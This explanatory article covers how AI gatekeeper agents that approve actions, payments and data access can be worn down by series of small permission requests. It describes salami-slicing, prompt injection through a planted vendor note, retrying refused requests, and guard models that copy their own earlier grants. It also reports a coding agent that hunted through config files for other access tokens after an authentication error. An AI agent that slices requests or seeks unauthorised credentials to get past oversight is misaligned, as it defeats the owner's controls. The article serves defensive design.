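# How a Gatekeeper Agent Should Judge Small Permission Requests That Add Up

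## What is a gatekeeper agent, and how do small permissions add up?

A gatekeeper agent is a person or program that decides whether others may use the resources it guards, which may be data, money, or tools such as an email account. The requester is the person or AI agent asking for access. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, often over many steps. The owner is the person or organisation that the resources belong to, and the gatekeeper applies the owner's rules. Bank clerks and archivists have long worked as gatekeepers. Now the requester is often an AI agent, and increasingly the gatekeeper is too.

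Many gatekeepers judge requests one at a time, while owners mostly care about their combined effect. A gatekeeper can therefore grant a series of small permissions that it would refuse if asked for them all at once. This can happen because a requester planned it or simply because nobody was keeping track of the total.

Some coding agents already have gatekeepers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that takes the user's place. This model reads the user's messages and the proposed command, and blocks the command if it looks dangerous and the user did not authorise it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic has since made this arrangement the default on several of its plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar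 reviewer. Codex may work freely inside a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer) but must ask before it acts outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, which denied seven.

Other gatekeepers handle money. Payouts.com sells agents that execute payouts and ask a person when a decision falls outside preset limits, according to Bacudo's *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the company set up in its offices, where one AI agent sold the goods and a second, called the CEO, had to approve its financial decisions. The CEO agent granted about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it denied. Gatekeepers can also protect private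 records. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a large model in the cloud plans the work while a small model on the user's device holds the private files and decides whether to carry out each of the cloud model's requests.

### Permission and authority

A permission allows one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a particular file. Authority is everything a requester can do at a given time with all its permissions, including what it can bring about through others. A gatekeeper grants permissions, but the harm a requester can do to the owner depends on its authority.

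This form of the distinction comes from *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 computer security paper by Miller and Shapiro. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and to talk to Bob, who doesn't have permission to read the file. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file even though he never gets permission. What Bob can do therefore depends on how Alice behaves as well as on the list of permissions. The list alone gives only a cautious bound, so the answer to whether Bob can do something is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

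In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) propose that owners state an agent's authority as a set of effects: what it may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. They point out that permission to use the "send mail" tool doesn't specify which mail the agent may send. Their proposal seems to match what owners want, but it makes the gatekeeper's job hard because someone has to know what each tool really does.

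### A market report

For example, a firm's gatekeeper might guard a customer database, a payment account and tool permissions. An agent in the marketing department sends it requests while compiling a market report. The owner has forbidden anyone to pay an unverified supplier more than $2,000 in total or to send customer records outside the firm.

| Request | Taken alone | Position if the gatekeeper grants it |
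|---|---|---|
| Four payments of $450 each to an unverified supplier of survey data | Each is far below $2,000 | The supplier has received $1,800 |
| A fifth payment of $450 | Identical to the other four | The supplier has received $2,250, which breaks the limit |
| Read access to customer records | The report needs customer figures | The requester can see the records, inside the firm |
| Write access to a shared folder | Colleagues want to see drafts | The requester can copy records into the folder |
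| Adding an outside analyst to the folder | The analyst is to comment on the draft | The analyst can open whatever is in the folder, records included |

No record has left the firm when the analyst joins the folder, but the requester now has the authority to send one out by saving a file. It may never need to ask the gatekeeper for anything again, so the gatekeeper's last good chance to object was when the requester asked to add the analyst.

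### Four ways in which grants add up

The simplest way small permissions add up is that their amounts sum to more than a limit allows. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is under the $100 limit, but the total is $270, which exceeds the daily limit. They compare this to the rules against structuring in finance, which apply to a series of related transactions because each one alone is unremarkable.

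A gatekeeper tends to go wrong in deciding what to add up, rather than in the addition itself. The total may still be growing when the gatekeeper checks it. In another of their examples, an insurer's system compares $210,000 of past losses with a $250,000 limit and passes the case, then receives a further claim for $75,000 that is never checked. The spending may also be spread over several requesters, since, as Wei and Xiong put it, two agents each permitted one purchase will buy two. Or it may move to a different category. After the CEO agent arrived in Anthropic's shop, discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it.

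Permissions can also become dangerous in combination, even when no quantity grows. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a simple example in which an agent reads a confidential document and then sends an external message, both of which it is allowed to do. The case of the analyst and the shared folder is a slower version of this. Firms have traditionally guarded against such combinations by dividing the work, so that one person orders goods and another pays for them. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can combine those separate controls under one identity.

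Answers can also add up to reveal private information that no single answer contains. Suppose the requester asks for the total that the firm's 41 customers in a small town spent last year, and later asks for the same total without the mayor. Each total is harmless on its own, but the difference between them is the amount the mayor spent.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. An assistant looking for a meeting time may tell others when its user is free or busy, but its choice of which slot to offer must not depend on why the user is busy. For example, two weeks might have the same free slots. In one, Wednesday's busy block is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers Tuesday. In the other, the block is a confidential interview and the assistant offers Thursday. Both offered slots really are free, but anyone who has noticed the pattern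 can now tell when there is an interview. This breaks the rule that the assistant should disclose the same thing whenever the purpose of the disclosure and the free/busy calendar are the same. Checking that rule requires comparing two situations, so a complete log of either week alone would show no violation. A gatekeeper also cannot undo the disclosure afterwards, because revoking read access does not take back what someone has already read.

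Each permission a gatekeeper grants makes it more likely to grant the next, whether or not the next is justified. Tian and colleagues measured this by giving a guard model a queue of ten items to act on, for instance old files to delete. The seventh item was off limits, say because a legal hold still applied to it. The only difference between runs was the third item, which was either an ordinary file or a look-alike that had been under the same kind of hold until the legal department lifted it, so deleting it was correct. In the most affected of 13 models, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5 per cent after an ordinary file to 47.1 per cent after the look-alike.

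The guard seems to copy its own earlier decisions. When the researchers edited the history so that the guard had skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the forbidden file as well. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87 per cent of the effect in every model they tried this on. The size of the problem varies widely, and two of the larger models lost about one point or less. All 13 models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the numbers do not carry over to the strongest models. The first decision in these runs was right, just as the gatekeeper in the market-report firm might properly have let an outside auditor into the folder last month under a confidentiality agreement. The analyst has no such agreement, but the request looks much the same.

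### Local and cumulative violations

A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as a single payment of $2,500 to the unverified supplier or an email to an outside address with the customer table attached. A cumulative violation is visible only when the request is considered together with earlier ones. The terms come from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a monitor built around them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the request is forbidden because the file's contents came from the raw invoices.

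Kurady and colleagues conclude from cases like these that no improvement in the accuracy of a check on single steps will catch them, because the evidence is not in any single step. Even a perfect reading of the fifth payment request shows only "$450". They also show that there may be no single step at fault. If the analyst had been in the shared folder from the start and the requester had asked for write access last, that request, about the most innocent on the list, would have completed the breach. Whichever request comes last completes the breach, and the order may be an accident of scheduling.

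Most of their cases are constructed illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. Pandey and colleagues provide some evidence of the frequency. An agent they built on an openly downloadable model went beyond its user's consent through a series of individually permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, resisted every kind of failure they tested it for, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the model.

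### Who is asking

A hostile requester may split a harmful request into small ones because it knows the gatekeeper would refuse the whole. Such a requester could be an AI agent pursuing its own goal, and it can spread its requests over a long period. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests for attacks that build up across separate sessions.

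A requester may also be working for someone else without its user knowing. In the invoice example, the agent copied the raw rows because a vendor's note contained planted instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The user was honest, and the agent had no plan to copy the rows until it read the note.

Over-eager requesters are trying to help. One coding agent in Anthropic's incident log hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens that might work.

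Some requesters are honest but have a task that grew. The market report was meant to cover one region, then the head of marketing wanted four more. Each region needs its own $450 survey, so the total paid to an unverified supplier would reach $2,250, which no one had planned. Persistence alone can also do damage. Tian and colleagues consider a requester that only resends a refused request in a new session. If the gatekeeper wrongly says yes with probability *p* each time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one wrong yes in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5 per cent, that chance passes one half on the fourteenth try.

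The five payment requests look the same whichever of these requesters sent them, so a gatekeeper that decides by guessing at motives will often be wrong. Anthropic's view is that the defence in every case is to block the action. Motive matters more for what happens after a refusal. An honest requester can explain what changed and get the supplier verified, while a hostile one will probably look for another way to get the payments through.

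### The two errors

A gatekeeper can err by granting permissions that add up to harm or by refusing useful work. The second error, a false refusal, is turning down a request that the owner would have wanted granted. A gatekeeper can easily avoid either error by committing the other. If it turned down every payment, it would never break the $2,000 limit, but the firm would have no market report. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted how many legitimate requests their reviewers approved as well as how many unsafe ones, since reviewers who reject everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

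If the gatekeeper wrongly refuses a request, it can grant it the next day with only a delay, but it can't take back customer records that have reached an outsider. This is a reason to lean towards refusal when a request could lead to a disclosure.

It is not a reason to lean very far toward caution, because friction also creates safety risks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, cites earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts granted more than they should have. Trębacz and colleagues saw something similar inside OpenAI, where constant interruptions led Codex users to switch to a mode with no gatekeeper or to write standing exceptions so broad that they had nearly the same effect. A sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python", and such a command can do almost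 anything.

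## Why do small steps succeed where one large request would fail?

Politicians and generals used small steps to get past opponents long before AI gatekeepers existed. This method is usually called salami tactics, which means reaching a large goal through steps that are each too small to provoke refusal. Most accounts credit the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communist Party after the Second World War. His party won 17 per cent of the vote in November 1945, while the rival Smallholders' Party won 56 per cent, but by 1948 the Communists controlled the country.

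In *How we took over Hungary*, Rákosi (1952) explained to party members how the party had gained power. When the party wanted something, it first estimated how others would react, and where possible it began with a modest claim. It asked for government control over the banks, and only later for the nationalisation of the largest ones. The nationalisation of industry followed in four or five phases over several years. Meanwhile, the party pressed the Smallholders to expel their own members, starting with 21 deputies in March 1946. Rákosi called this work salami tactics. The party also kept quiet about its final aim, because even a theoretical discussion of it would have alarmed its coalition partners.

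The small steps worked partly because Soviet troops occupied Hungary. TIME reported in April 1952 that Rákosi had admitted no open armed revolt was possible while they were there. He also made an exception for the state security police, which the party took over completely on the first day and used as a weapon in the later struggles. A gatekeeper might watch for similar requests, such as the right to approve other agents' requests, since they make all the later slices easier.

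The salami image is older than the speech, since Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, quotes a Budapest joke from June 1947 that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, argues that commentators imposed the pattern in hindsight on events that were more muddled and opportunistic. That may well be right, but opportunism can produce the same series of small steps as a plan.

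### The child at the water's edge

Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, suggested that a child must have invented salami tactics. A parent tells the child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his bare feet in the water, so he isn't yet "in" it. Then he stands up, with no more of him under water than before. He wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper and argues that it averages out because he keeps coming back. Soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

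Each of the child's arguments is quite good, but each compares his new position with the last one his parent accepted instead of with the original order to stay out of the water.

Schelling was writing about military commitments, such as a promise to defend a border. Every such commitment has a threshold below which nobody acts on it. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across the line. The threshold is vague because nobody can list in advance every intrusion that counts, so the other side can test it. It might fly over a border and, if it meets resistance, claim the flight was an accident. If nobody objects, it goes a little further. Each intrusion that passes without a response sets a precedent, which raises the threshold and weakens everyone's belief in the commitment. The next step can then be larger than the first could have been. If the steps are small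 enough, no single one clearly calls for a response.

In the market-report example, the firm's rule against sending customer records outside has a vague threshold of this kind. The marketing agent might first ask to send the outside analyst sales totals by region, which nobody would call customer records. It might then ask to send totals by town, then by town and age group, and then individual purchases with the names removed. The rule doesn't specify when a statistic becomes a record, so if the gatekeeper refuses the fourth request, the agent can fairly ask why the third was acceptable.

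Salami tactics sometimes fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had pushed for a long time in Cuba without realising that American patience was limited. A vague threshold can deter small violations as well as encourage them, and Schelling suggested that a country that can't respond to every one might benefit from a reputation for occasionally being unreasonable about one. A gatekeeper could do something similar by picking some small requests at random and examining them as closely as large ones.

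### When slicing pays

Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, built a model of when the method is worth using. It concerns faits accomplis, which are changes that one state makes without its rival's consent, so that the rival must either accept them or try to reverse them. Let *r* be what it costs the rival to retaliate, *v* the chance that retaliation reverses the change, *i* the loss from this change, and *x* the further losses the rival expects if it lets this one pass. The rival does best to give way when

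*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*).

Five conditions favour salami tactics, including those on the aggressor's side of the calculation. Maass found all five in the American takeover of Florida, which Spain ceded in 1819 after years of small seizures.

| Condition | In Florida | For a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation is costly | Spain's empire was collapsing and could not afford a war | Refusing holds up useful work or brings complaints |
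| The step is hard to reverse | Rebels seized the fort at Baton Rouge, and the United States annexed the district a month later | The requester cannot unread the data or return the money |
| The step is cheap | President Madison began by sending one man to West Florida | An AI agent can write another request in seconds |
| Suspicion is easy to calm | American leaders blamed private adventurers and pleaded self-defence | Every request comes with a believable reason |
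| Further gains lie ahead | Six years after renouncing Texas, the United States was seeking to move the border into it | Each grant makes another one useful, as read access does for write access |

The fourth condition probably matters most for a gatekeeper. Requesters ask in advance, so a refusal normally prevents the step and *v* is close to 1. Suppose a requester will make ten requests, each for a step that does 1 unit of irreversible harm. A firm refusal would lose 3 units of goodwill but end the series. A gatekeeper that treats each request as if no more will follow compares 3 with 1 and approves it. After ten approvals, it has allowed 10 units of harm to avoid losing 3 units of goodwill.

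A gatekeeper that foresaw the whole series would refuse the first request. Noticing the pattern late is much less useful. By the ninth request, only 2 units of harm are left to prevent and refusing would lose 3, so the gatekeeper is right to approve again.

The threat of punishment doesn't always help either. Maass thinks Russia probably expected sanctions when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and went ahead because it valued the peninsula highly and nobody was likely to reverse the annexation. He therefore advises defenders to make the step itself difficult rather than rely on threats of military retaliation. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper should not approve an irreversible action just because it can penalise the requester later.

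### Does a yes invite a larger demand?

Tirole (2016), in *From Bottom of the Barrel to Cream of the Crop*, found conditions under which a requester who gets a yes should not ask for more next time. The working paper *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) restates the basic model. In each period, a proposer makes a demand *x*, and the receiver either accepts, which continues the relationship, or quits for good. A receiver that quits loses θ in each period, and only the receiver knows θ. In a single round, the receiver accepts whenever θ is at least *x*. For a gatekeeper, quitting would mean cutting the requester off altogether.

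If the proposer values a demand at its face amount, the best single demand maximises *x*(1 − *F*(*x*)), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that θ is below *x*. In Tirole's result, the proposer makes this demand in every period.

For example, suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 100. The best first demand is 50, which about half of all receivers accept. If a receiver accepts, the proposer knows that θ is at least 50, so a second demand for 50 is certain to succeed. A demand for 60 would succeed 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth only 48 on average, and less after counting the later payments that the proposer loses if the receiver quits. The receivers who left at 50 would have left at 60 too, so their departure doesn't make the increase any more attractive.

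Gieczewski shows that a little noise can overturn this. Suppose the receiver's willingness to accept varies slightly from period to period, and the proposer can't see the variation before making a demand. Once the least tolerant receivers have left, there is some demand that all the others would accept even on their worst day. A slightly larger demand causes a break only if the receiver is among the least tolerant of those remaining and is also close to its worst day. If the increase is small enough that each of these has a 1 in 100 chance, both happen about once in 10,000 times. Halving a small increase roughly halves the gain but cuts the risk to about a quarter. A small enough increase is therefore worth trying, and so is the one after it. The demands creep up, sometimes with a sudden jump, until the receiver quits.

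The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The proposer can't see the noise in advance.** If it can, Tirole's result changes little.
- **The receiver is less patient than the proposer,** if the proposer can commit to a whole series of demands at the start. A more patient receiver may stay for ever, because the prospect of large demands later would make it leave early, and the proposer takes this into account.
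- **Extreme noise is very rare, or behaviour changes smoothly as demands rise,** if the proposer can't commit and the receiver cares about the future.

Gieczewski's slides on the paper list stable preferences and transparency among the things that reduce slicing. A gatekeeper whose answers vary with the wording of a request or the time of day therefore encourages small increases. This is in tension with Schelling's advice to be unpredictable now and then. The difference seems to be that a tiny step carries only a tiny risk in Gieczewski's model, whereas any violation, however small, can provoke an overreaction in Schelling's approach.

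Gieczewski also describes older models in which slicing works without hidden information. Each concession weakens the receiver, who can no longer resist by the time the demands become painful. The shared folder in the market-report example is similar, because refusals achieve nothing once the analyst has joined.

### The first request as a special case

Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, explain slicing by what an onlooker can infer from the first step. In their model an attacker moves against one victim, and a second potential victim must decide whether to help. The two can resist effectively together but not alone. If the second victim knew that she was next, she would join, so the attacker could not take both without a fight. But the attacker may have had a special reason for choosing the first victim. The second stays out when

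Pr(she is next) ≤ (*p*ℓ + *d*)/ℓ,

where ℓ is the loss from being conquered, *d* the cost of fighting, and *p* the chance of losing even when both fight.

Surprisingly, slicing can become easier when attacks are more burdensome for the attacker, because onlookers assume that anyone who attacked anyway must have had an exceptional reason. In a simple version of the model, the attacker's values for the two targets are independent random draws between 0 and 1, and it first attacks the one it values more. If each attack subtracts *c* from the attacker's gain, and the attacker expects no resistance, the chance that it then attacks the second target is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). This is 82 per cent when *c* is 0.1 and 33 per cent when *c* is 0.5.

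A firm with separate gatekeepers for data and money has the same problem if each sees only its own requests. Even a single gatekeeper may reason this way about future requests. A request with three signatures and a long justification looks like a one-off exception, and the effort behind it makes the gatekeeper less likely to ask whether more will follow.

### People who have already said yes

In these models, everyone calculates. People may also become more willing to agree simply because they have agreed before, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned some housewives in California and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing the household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53 per cent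 agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who had not been called before.

In a second experiment, people first agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, and 76 per cent agreed. Only 17 per cent agreed when the large sign was the first request. Even among people who had first signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, nearly half agreed to the large sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing once leads people to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

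Later research found much weaker effects. Beaman and colleagues, in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), combined the published experiments and found a small average effect, with nearly half the studies showing no effect or the reverse. In *When Compliance Backfires* (1999), Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger found that people were less willing than usual to agree to a second request when the same person made it straight after the first.

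People can also be more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a large one. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo, and 17 per cent agreed. When they first asked other students for two years of weekly counselling, which everyone refused, 50 per cent then agreed to the zoo trip. A modest request that follows a refused one therefore deserves the same scrutiny as one that follows a grant.

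In all these experiments, people decided whether to do a favour for a stranger, and nobody had given them rules to apply. The results are therefore only weak evidence about how a clerk with a written limit of $2,000 would behave.

### How one decision eases the next

Volokh, a legal scholar, asked in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) how a decision someone supports can lead to a later one they oppose. Several of the mechanisms he describes work even if everyone involved is sensible.

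The first decision may make the second easier to carry out. A city that has bought street cameras to deter crime can add face recognition for much less than it would have cost to start from nothing. Similarly, once a firm has connected an agent to its customer database, giving the agent access to another table takes almost no work, so the effort required no longer helps protect the data.

Granting one request can also make refusing the next look like unequal treatment. If the state pays for pupils to attend secular private schools, refusing to pay for religious ones can look like discrimination. Similarly, if a gatekeeper has let an outside auditor into the shared folder, the analyst will argue that outsiders are evidently allowed. The gatekeeper can answer this if it recorded that it admitted the auditor because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

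Decisions also change attitudes, because people take what the law allows as a guide to what is right. A gatekeeper that treats old grants as evidence of the owner's wishes makes a similar inference, and in Tian and colleagues' experiment, the guard models that copied their own earlier decisions may have done something like this. Volokh adds that people don't examine small changes, because doing so takes effort, and that one decision can shift power towards those who want the next. He treats these effects as drawbacks to weigh against the benefits of the first decision, which may still be worth making.

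### How a gatekeeper differs from a state

A gatekeeper that refuses a $450 payment usually risks a delay and an annoyed colleague, while a state that resists a small intrusion may have to risk a war. For the gatekeeper, *r* in Maass's formula is small and *v* is close to 1, so giving way is rarely the better choice. The gatekeeper can also keep exact records, such as a payment log that shows the total to the cent, and the owner can set a limit in advance. Nobody can measure how far a rival has eroded a commitment to defend a border. Many grants are also reversible. Spain could not retake Florida, but a gatekeeper can withdraw write access to a folder as soon as an outsider joins it.

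Salami tactics should therefore work badly against an attentive gatekeeper. When they succeed, it is most likely because the gatekeeper didn't look at the total or didn't expect more requests to follow. Records of earlier requests help only if the gatekeeper reads them. An AI gatekeeper that starts each session with no memory of the last is like Che and colleagues' onlooker, who sees one step and guesses at the rest.

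Revoking a permission can't recover data already read, though, and it becomes more disruptive once people have built their work around the permission. Withdrawing the marketing team's folder access the day before the report is due would disrupt their work far more than refusing it at the start.

Perhaps the largest difference is that Maass's model describes rivals, for whom one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas most requesters work for the owner, who wants them to succeed. A gatekeeper that treated every second request as part of a salami tactic would refuse a great deal of honest work. Each refusal might do little harm, but the harm adds up, as it did for the OpenAI staff who switched off their gatekeeper.

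## Should the gatekeeper judge each request or the total it leads to?

A gatekeeper should judge each request by the total it leads to. Let *S* be everything the gatekeeper has already granted or disclosed, *r* the new request, and *F* the set of states the owner has forbidden. The gatekeeper should refuse *r* if *S* and *r* together would produce a state in *F*, even if *r* alone would break no rule. This test doesn't require the gatekeeper to guess whether *r* belongs to a series. In the market-report example, the fifth payment of $450 breaks no rule alone, but the gatekeeper should refuse it because *S* already includes $1,800 in payments.

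Most access control still evaluates *r* alone. *Bounded Agents* points out that the usual methods decide by the requester's role or a list of permitted tools, and ignore how earlier actions affect the safety of the next one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a checklist for people who deploy agents, which includes the question of whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. According to the paper, most deployments currently have no satisfactory answer.

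*S* has to contain more than a list of permissions. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built updates its record after every action, including which files came from which others and who can open them. A new file inherits the history of every source the agent used to write it, even though the agent may not have copied from all of them. The monitor then checks the proposed action against the owner's rules and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its record has gaps, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for safety.

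The record should also include grants that the requester hasn't used yet. Suppose two agents work on a task that allows one purchase. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a shared reservation, so that the purchase counts as taken as soon as one agent has permission to make it. The paper also notes that revoking a permission prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first one went through. Until the gatekeeper knows, it should probably assume that the first attempt succeeded.

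### Split-proof rules

A rule is split-proof if its verdict on a total does not depend on how the requester divided it. A fixed limit on single requests is not split-proof unless it is so low that it blocks everything. If the limit is *L*, a requester can obtain any total *T* by making *T*/*L* requests, rounded up. For example, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) mentions a trading agent with a limit of $10,000 per order. If that were its only limit, it could trade $1 million in 100 orders. With a limit of $1,000, it would need 1,000 orders, which an AI agent can write in minutes.

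If the gatekeeper tests *S* and *r* together, splitting *r* into parts doesn't change whether the requester can get all of it, as long as further grants can't make a forbidden state acceptable again. If the owner would allow the state after all of *r*, the owner would also allow every state on the way, so the gatekeeper grants every part. If the owner forbids the final state, the gatekeeper refuses some part before the requester gets there. A requester that splits $2,250 into five payments still gets $1,800, but it could have had $1,800 in a single payment.

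Sometimes a later step makes a state acceptable, as when the outside analyst signs a confidentiality agreement. In that case, the gatekeeper should get the signature before it opens the folder.

The term comes from economics. Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, studied people waiting for their jobs to be served. If the shortest jobs go first, someone can wait less by splitting a job into smaller ones. If the longest go first, merging several jobs helps instead. Moulin found that every procedure that doesn't use chance can be manipulated by splitting or merging. If people care only about their average wait, a lottery can remove the advantage of both. It draws the job to be served last, with each job's chance proportional to its size, then repeats the draw for the remaining jobs.

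American banks have long had a rule against splitting. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a guide from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, explains that a bank must report large cash transactions. The bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in cash in or cash out during a business day. It has to add up transactions at all its domestic branches. The rule covers transactions split within a day but not across days, which is one reason for the separate rules against structuring.

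The condition about knowledge matters when a customer splits a transaction between agents. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, considered a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer firm on one day, to be sent to the same person. Each agent knows about only its own transaction, but the firm knows about both, so only the firm's record shows the $14,000 total. A company with several gatekeepers likewise needs one shared *S*.

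### Pricing each grant

Many harms grow gradually, without a clear forbidden state. The gatekeeper then has to weigh the harm each grant adds against its benefit. Suppose each grant is worth 5 units to the owner and *n* grants together do *n*² units of harm. The *n*th grant then adds *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1 units of harm.

| Grants | Harm added by the last one | Total benefit | Total harm | Net |
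|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 19 | 50 | 100 | −50 |

A gatekeeper that judges every request as if it were the first counts a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1 each time. After ten requests, it has allowed a total harm of 100 for a total benefit of 50, and it would still grant an eleventh. A gatekeeper that counts the harm each request actually adds stops at the third, where the added harm equals the benefit.

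Both gatekeepers reason about one grant at a time. The first goes wrong because it ignores *S*, so it assumes each of the ten grants adds the same amount as the first. Marginal reasoning, which means weighing only what the next step adds, works well here if the gatekeeper gets those amounts right. The correct amounts for ten grants add up to exactly 100, however the requester groups them.

The gatekeeper should also check that each grant in a bundle adds more benefit than harm. Four grants requested together offer 20 of benefit for 16 of harm, but the fourth adds 7 of harm for 5 of benefit, so the gatekeeper should grant three and refuse the fourth. If it judged only the bundle's total, a requester could get more by merging its requests, as in Moulin's queues. The gatekeeper can apply this rule with a permission budget that deducts more for each new grant as the requester's authority grows.

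### When the harm comes all at once

Estimating each request's harm correctly isn't enough if the harm has a threshold. Suppose the first nine grants do no harm and the tenth does 100 units of harm. A gatekeeper that never made mistakes could grant the first nine, gain 45 units of benefit for the owner, and refuse the tenth.

Real gatekeepers make mistakes. If this one has a 17 per cent chance of wrongly granting the tenth request, granting the ninth brings an expected loss of about 17 for a benefit of 5. The gatekeeper should therefore refuse the ninth, even though it is harmless in itself, unless the chance of a later mistake is below 5 per cent. If the requester could ask for the tenth grant ten times, the gatekeeper would need to err on fewer than about one in 200 tries to stay below that threshold.

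Planning to stop after eight grants is best if the requester tries once for each further step and the gatekeeper's mistakes are independent. The harm then happens only if the gatekeeper makes two mistakes in a row, and the expected loss falls to about 3. Stopping after seven would cut that loss to about 0.5 but give up another 5 of benefit. Stopping earlier might make sense for an AI gatekeeper that copies its own earlier decisions, like the guard models Tian and colleagues tested, because one mistake would make the next more likely.

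With the shared folder, the gatekeeper may never see the tenth request. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the marketing agent will later save customer records there, the expected harm from adding the analyst to the folder is a tenth of the harm from disclosure.

### The self-torturer

Sometimes the harm of each step is too small or vague to measure. Quinn (1990) described an extreme case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may try all the settings, and then he must either stay where he was or move up by one and receive $10,000. He can never go back down for good. Each increase seems worth taking, but at 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be rid of the device.

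The marketing agent's requests for ever more detailed sales figures put a gatekeeper in a similar position.

*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) argues that Quinn's reasoning contains a mistake. The settings differ even if the man can't feel the difference in a single comparison. If he tried each one many times and described the pain, he might call one setting "slightly painful" on 96.3 per cent of tries and the next on 96 per cent. He should take this as evidence that the second hurts a little more. At some point the extra pain will no longer be worth $10,000, and he should stop there.

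Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares this to the economists' view that society should accept more pollution only while the next unit brings more benefit than harm. Each extra $10,000 is worth less to the man as he gets richer, while each increase in pain is about as bad as the last, so there must be a best place to stop, even if he can't find it exactly. The same is true for the gatekeeper with the *n*² harms, except that each approval brings the same benefit and more harm than the last.

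Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, weren't satisfied with this reply. They imagine a man with chronic back pain who is offered $100,000 to take a single injection that would make the pain imperceptibly worse. If no more injections will follow, he should surely accept, however much pain he is already in. But if the next step stopped being worthwhile at one particular setting, a man already in that much pain would have to refuse. So whether he should accept seems to depend on whether the choice is part of a series.

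They also point to cases where every step carries the same risk. If each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, the smoker faces an identical choice every time. If he weighs one cigarette at a time, he should either never smoke or never stop. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then quit. Similarly, each permission a gatekeeper grants might carry an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak. After 1,000 grants, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent, even though no grant looked worse than the others.

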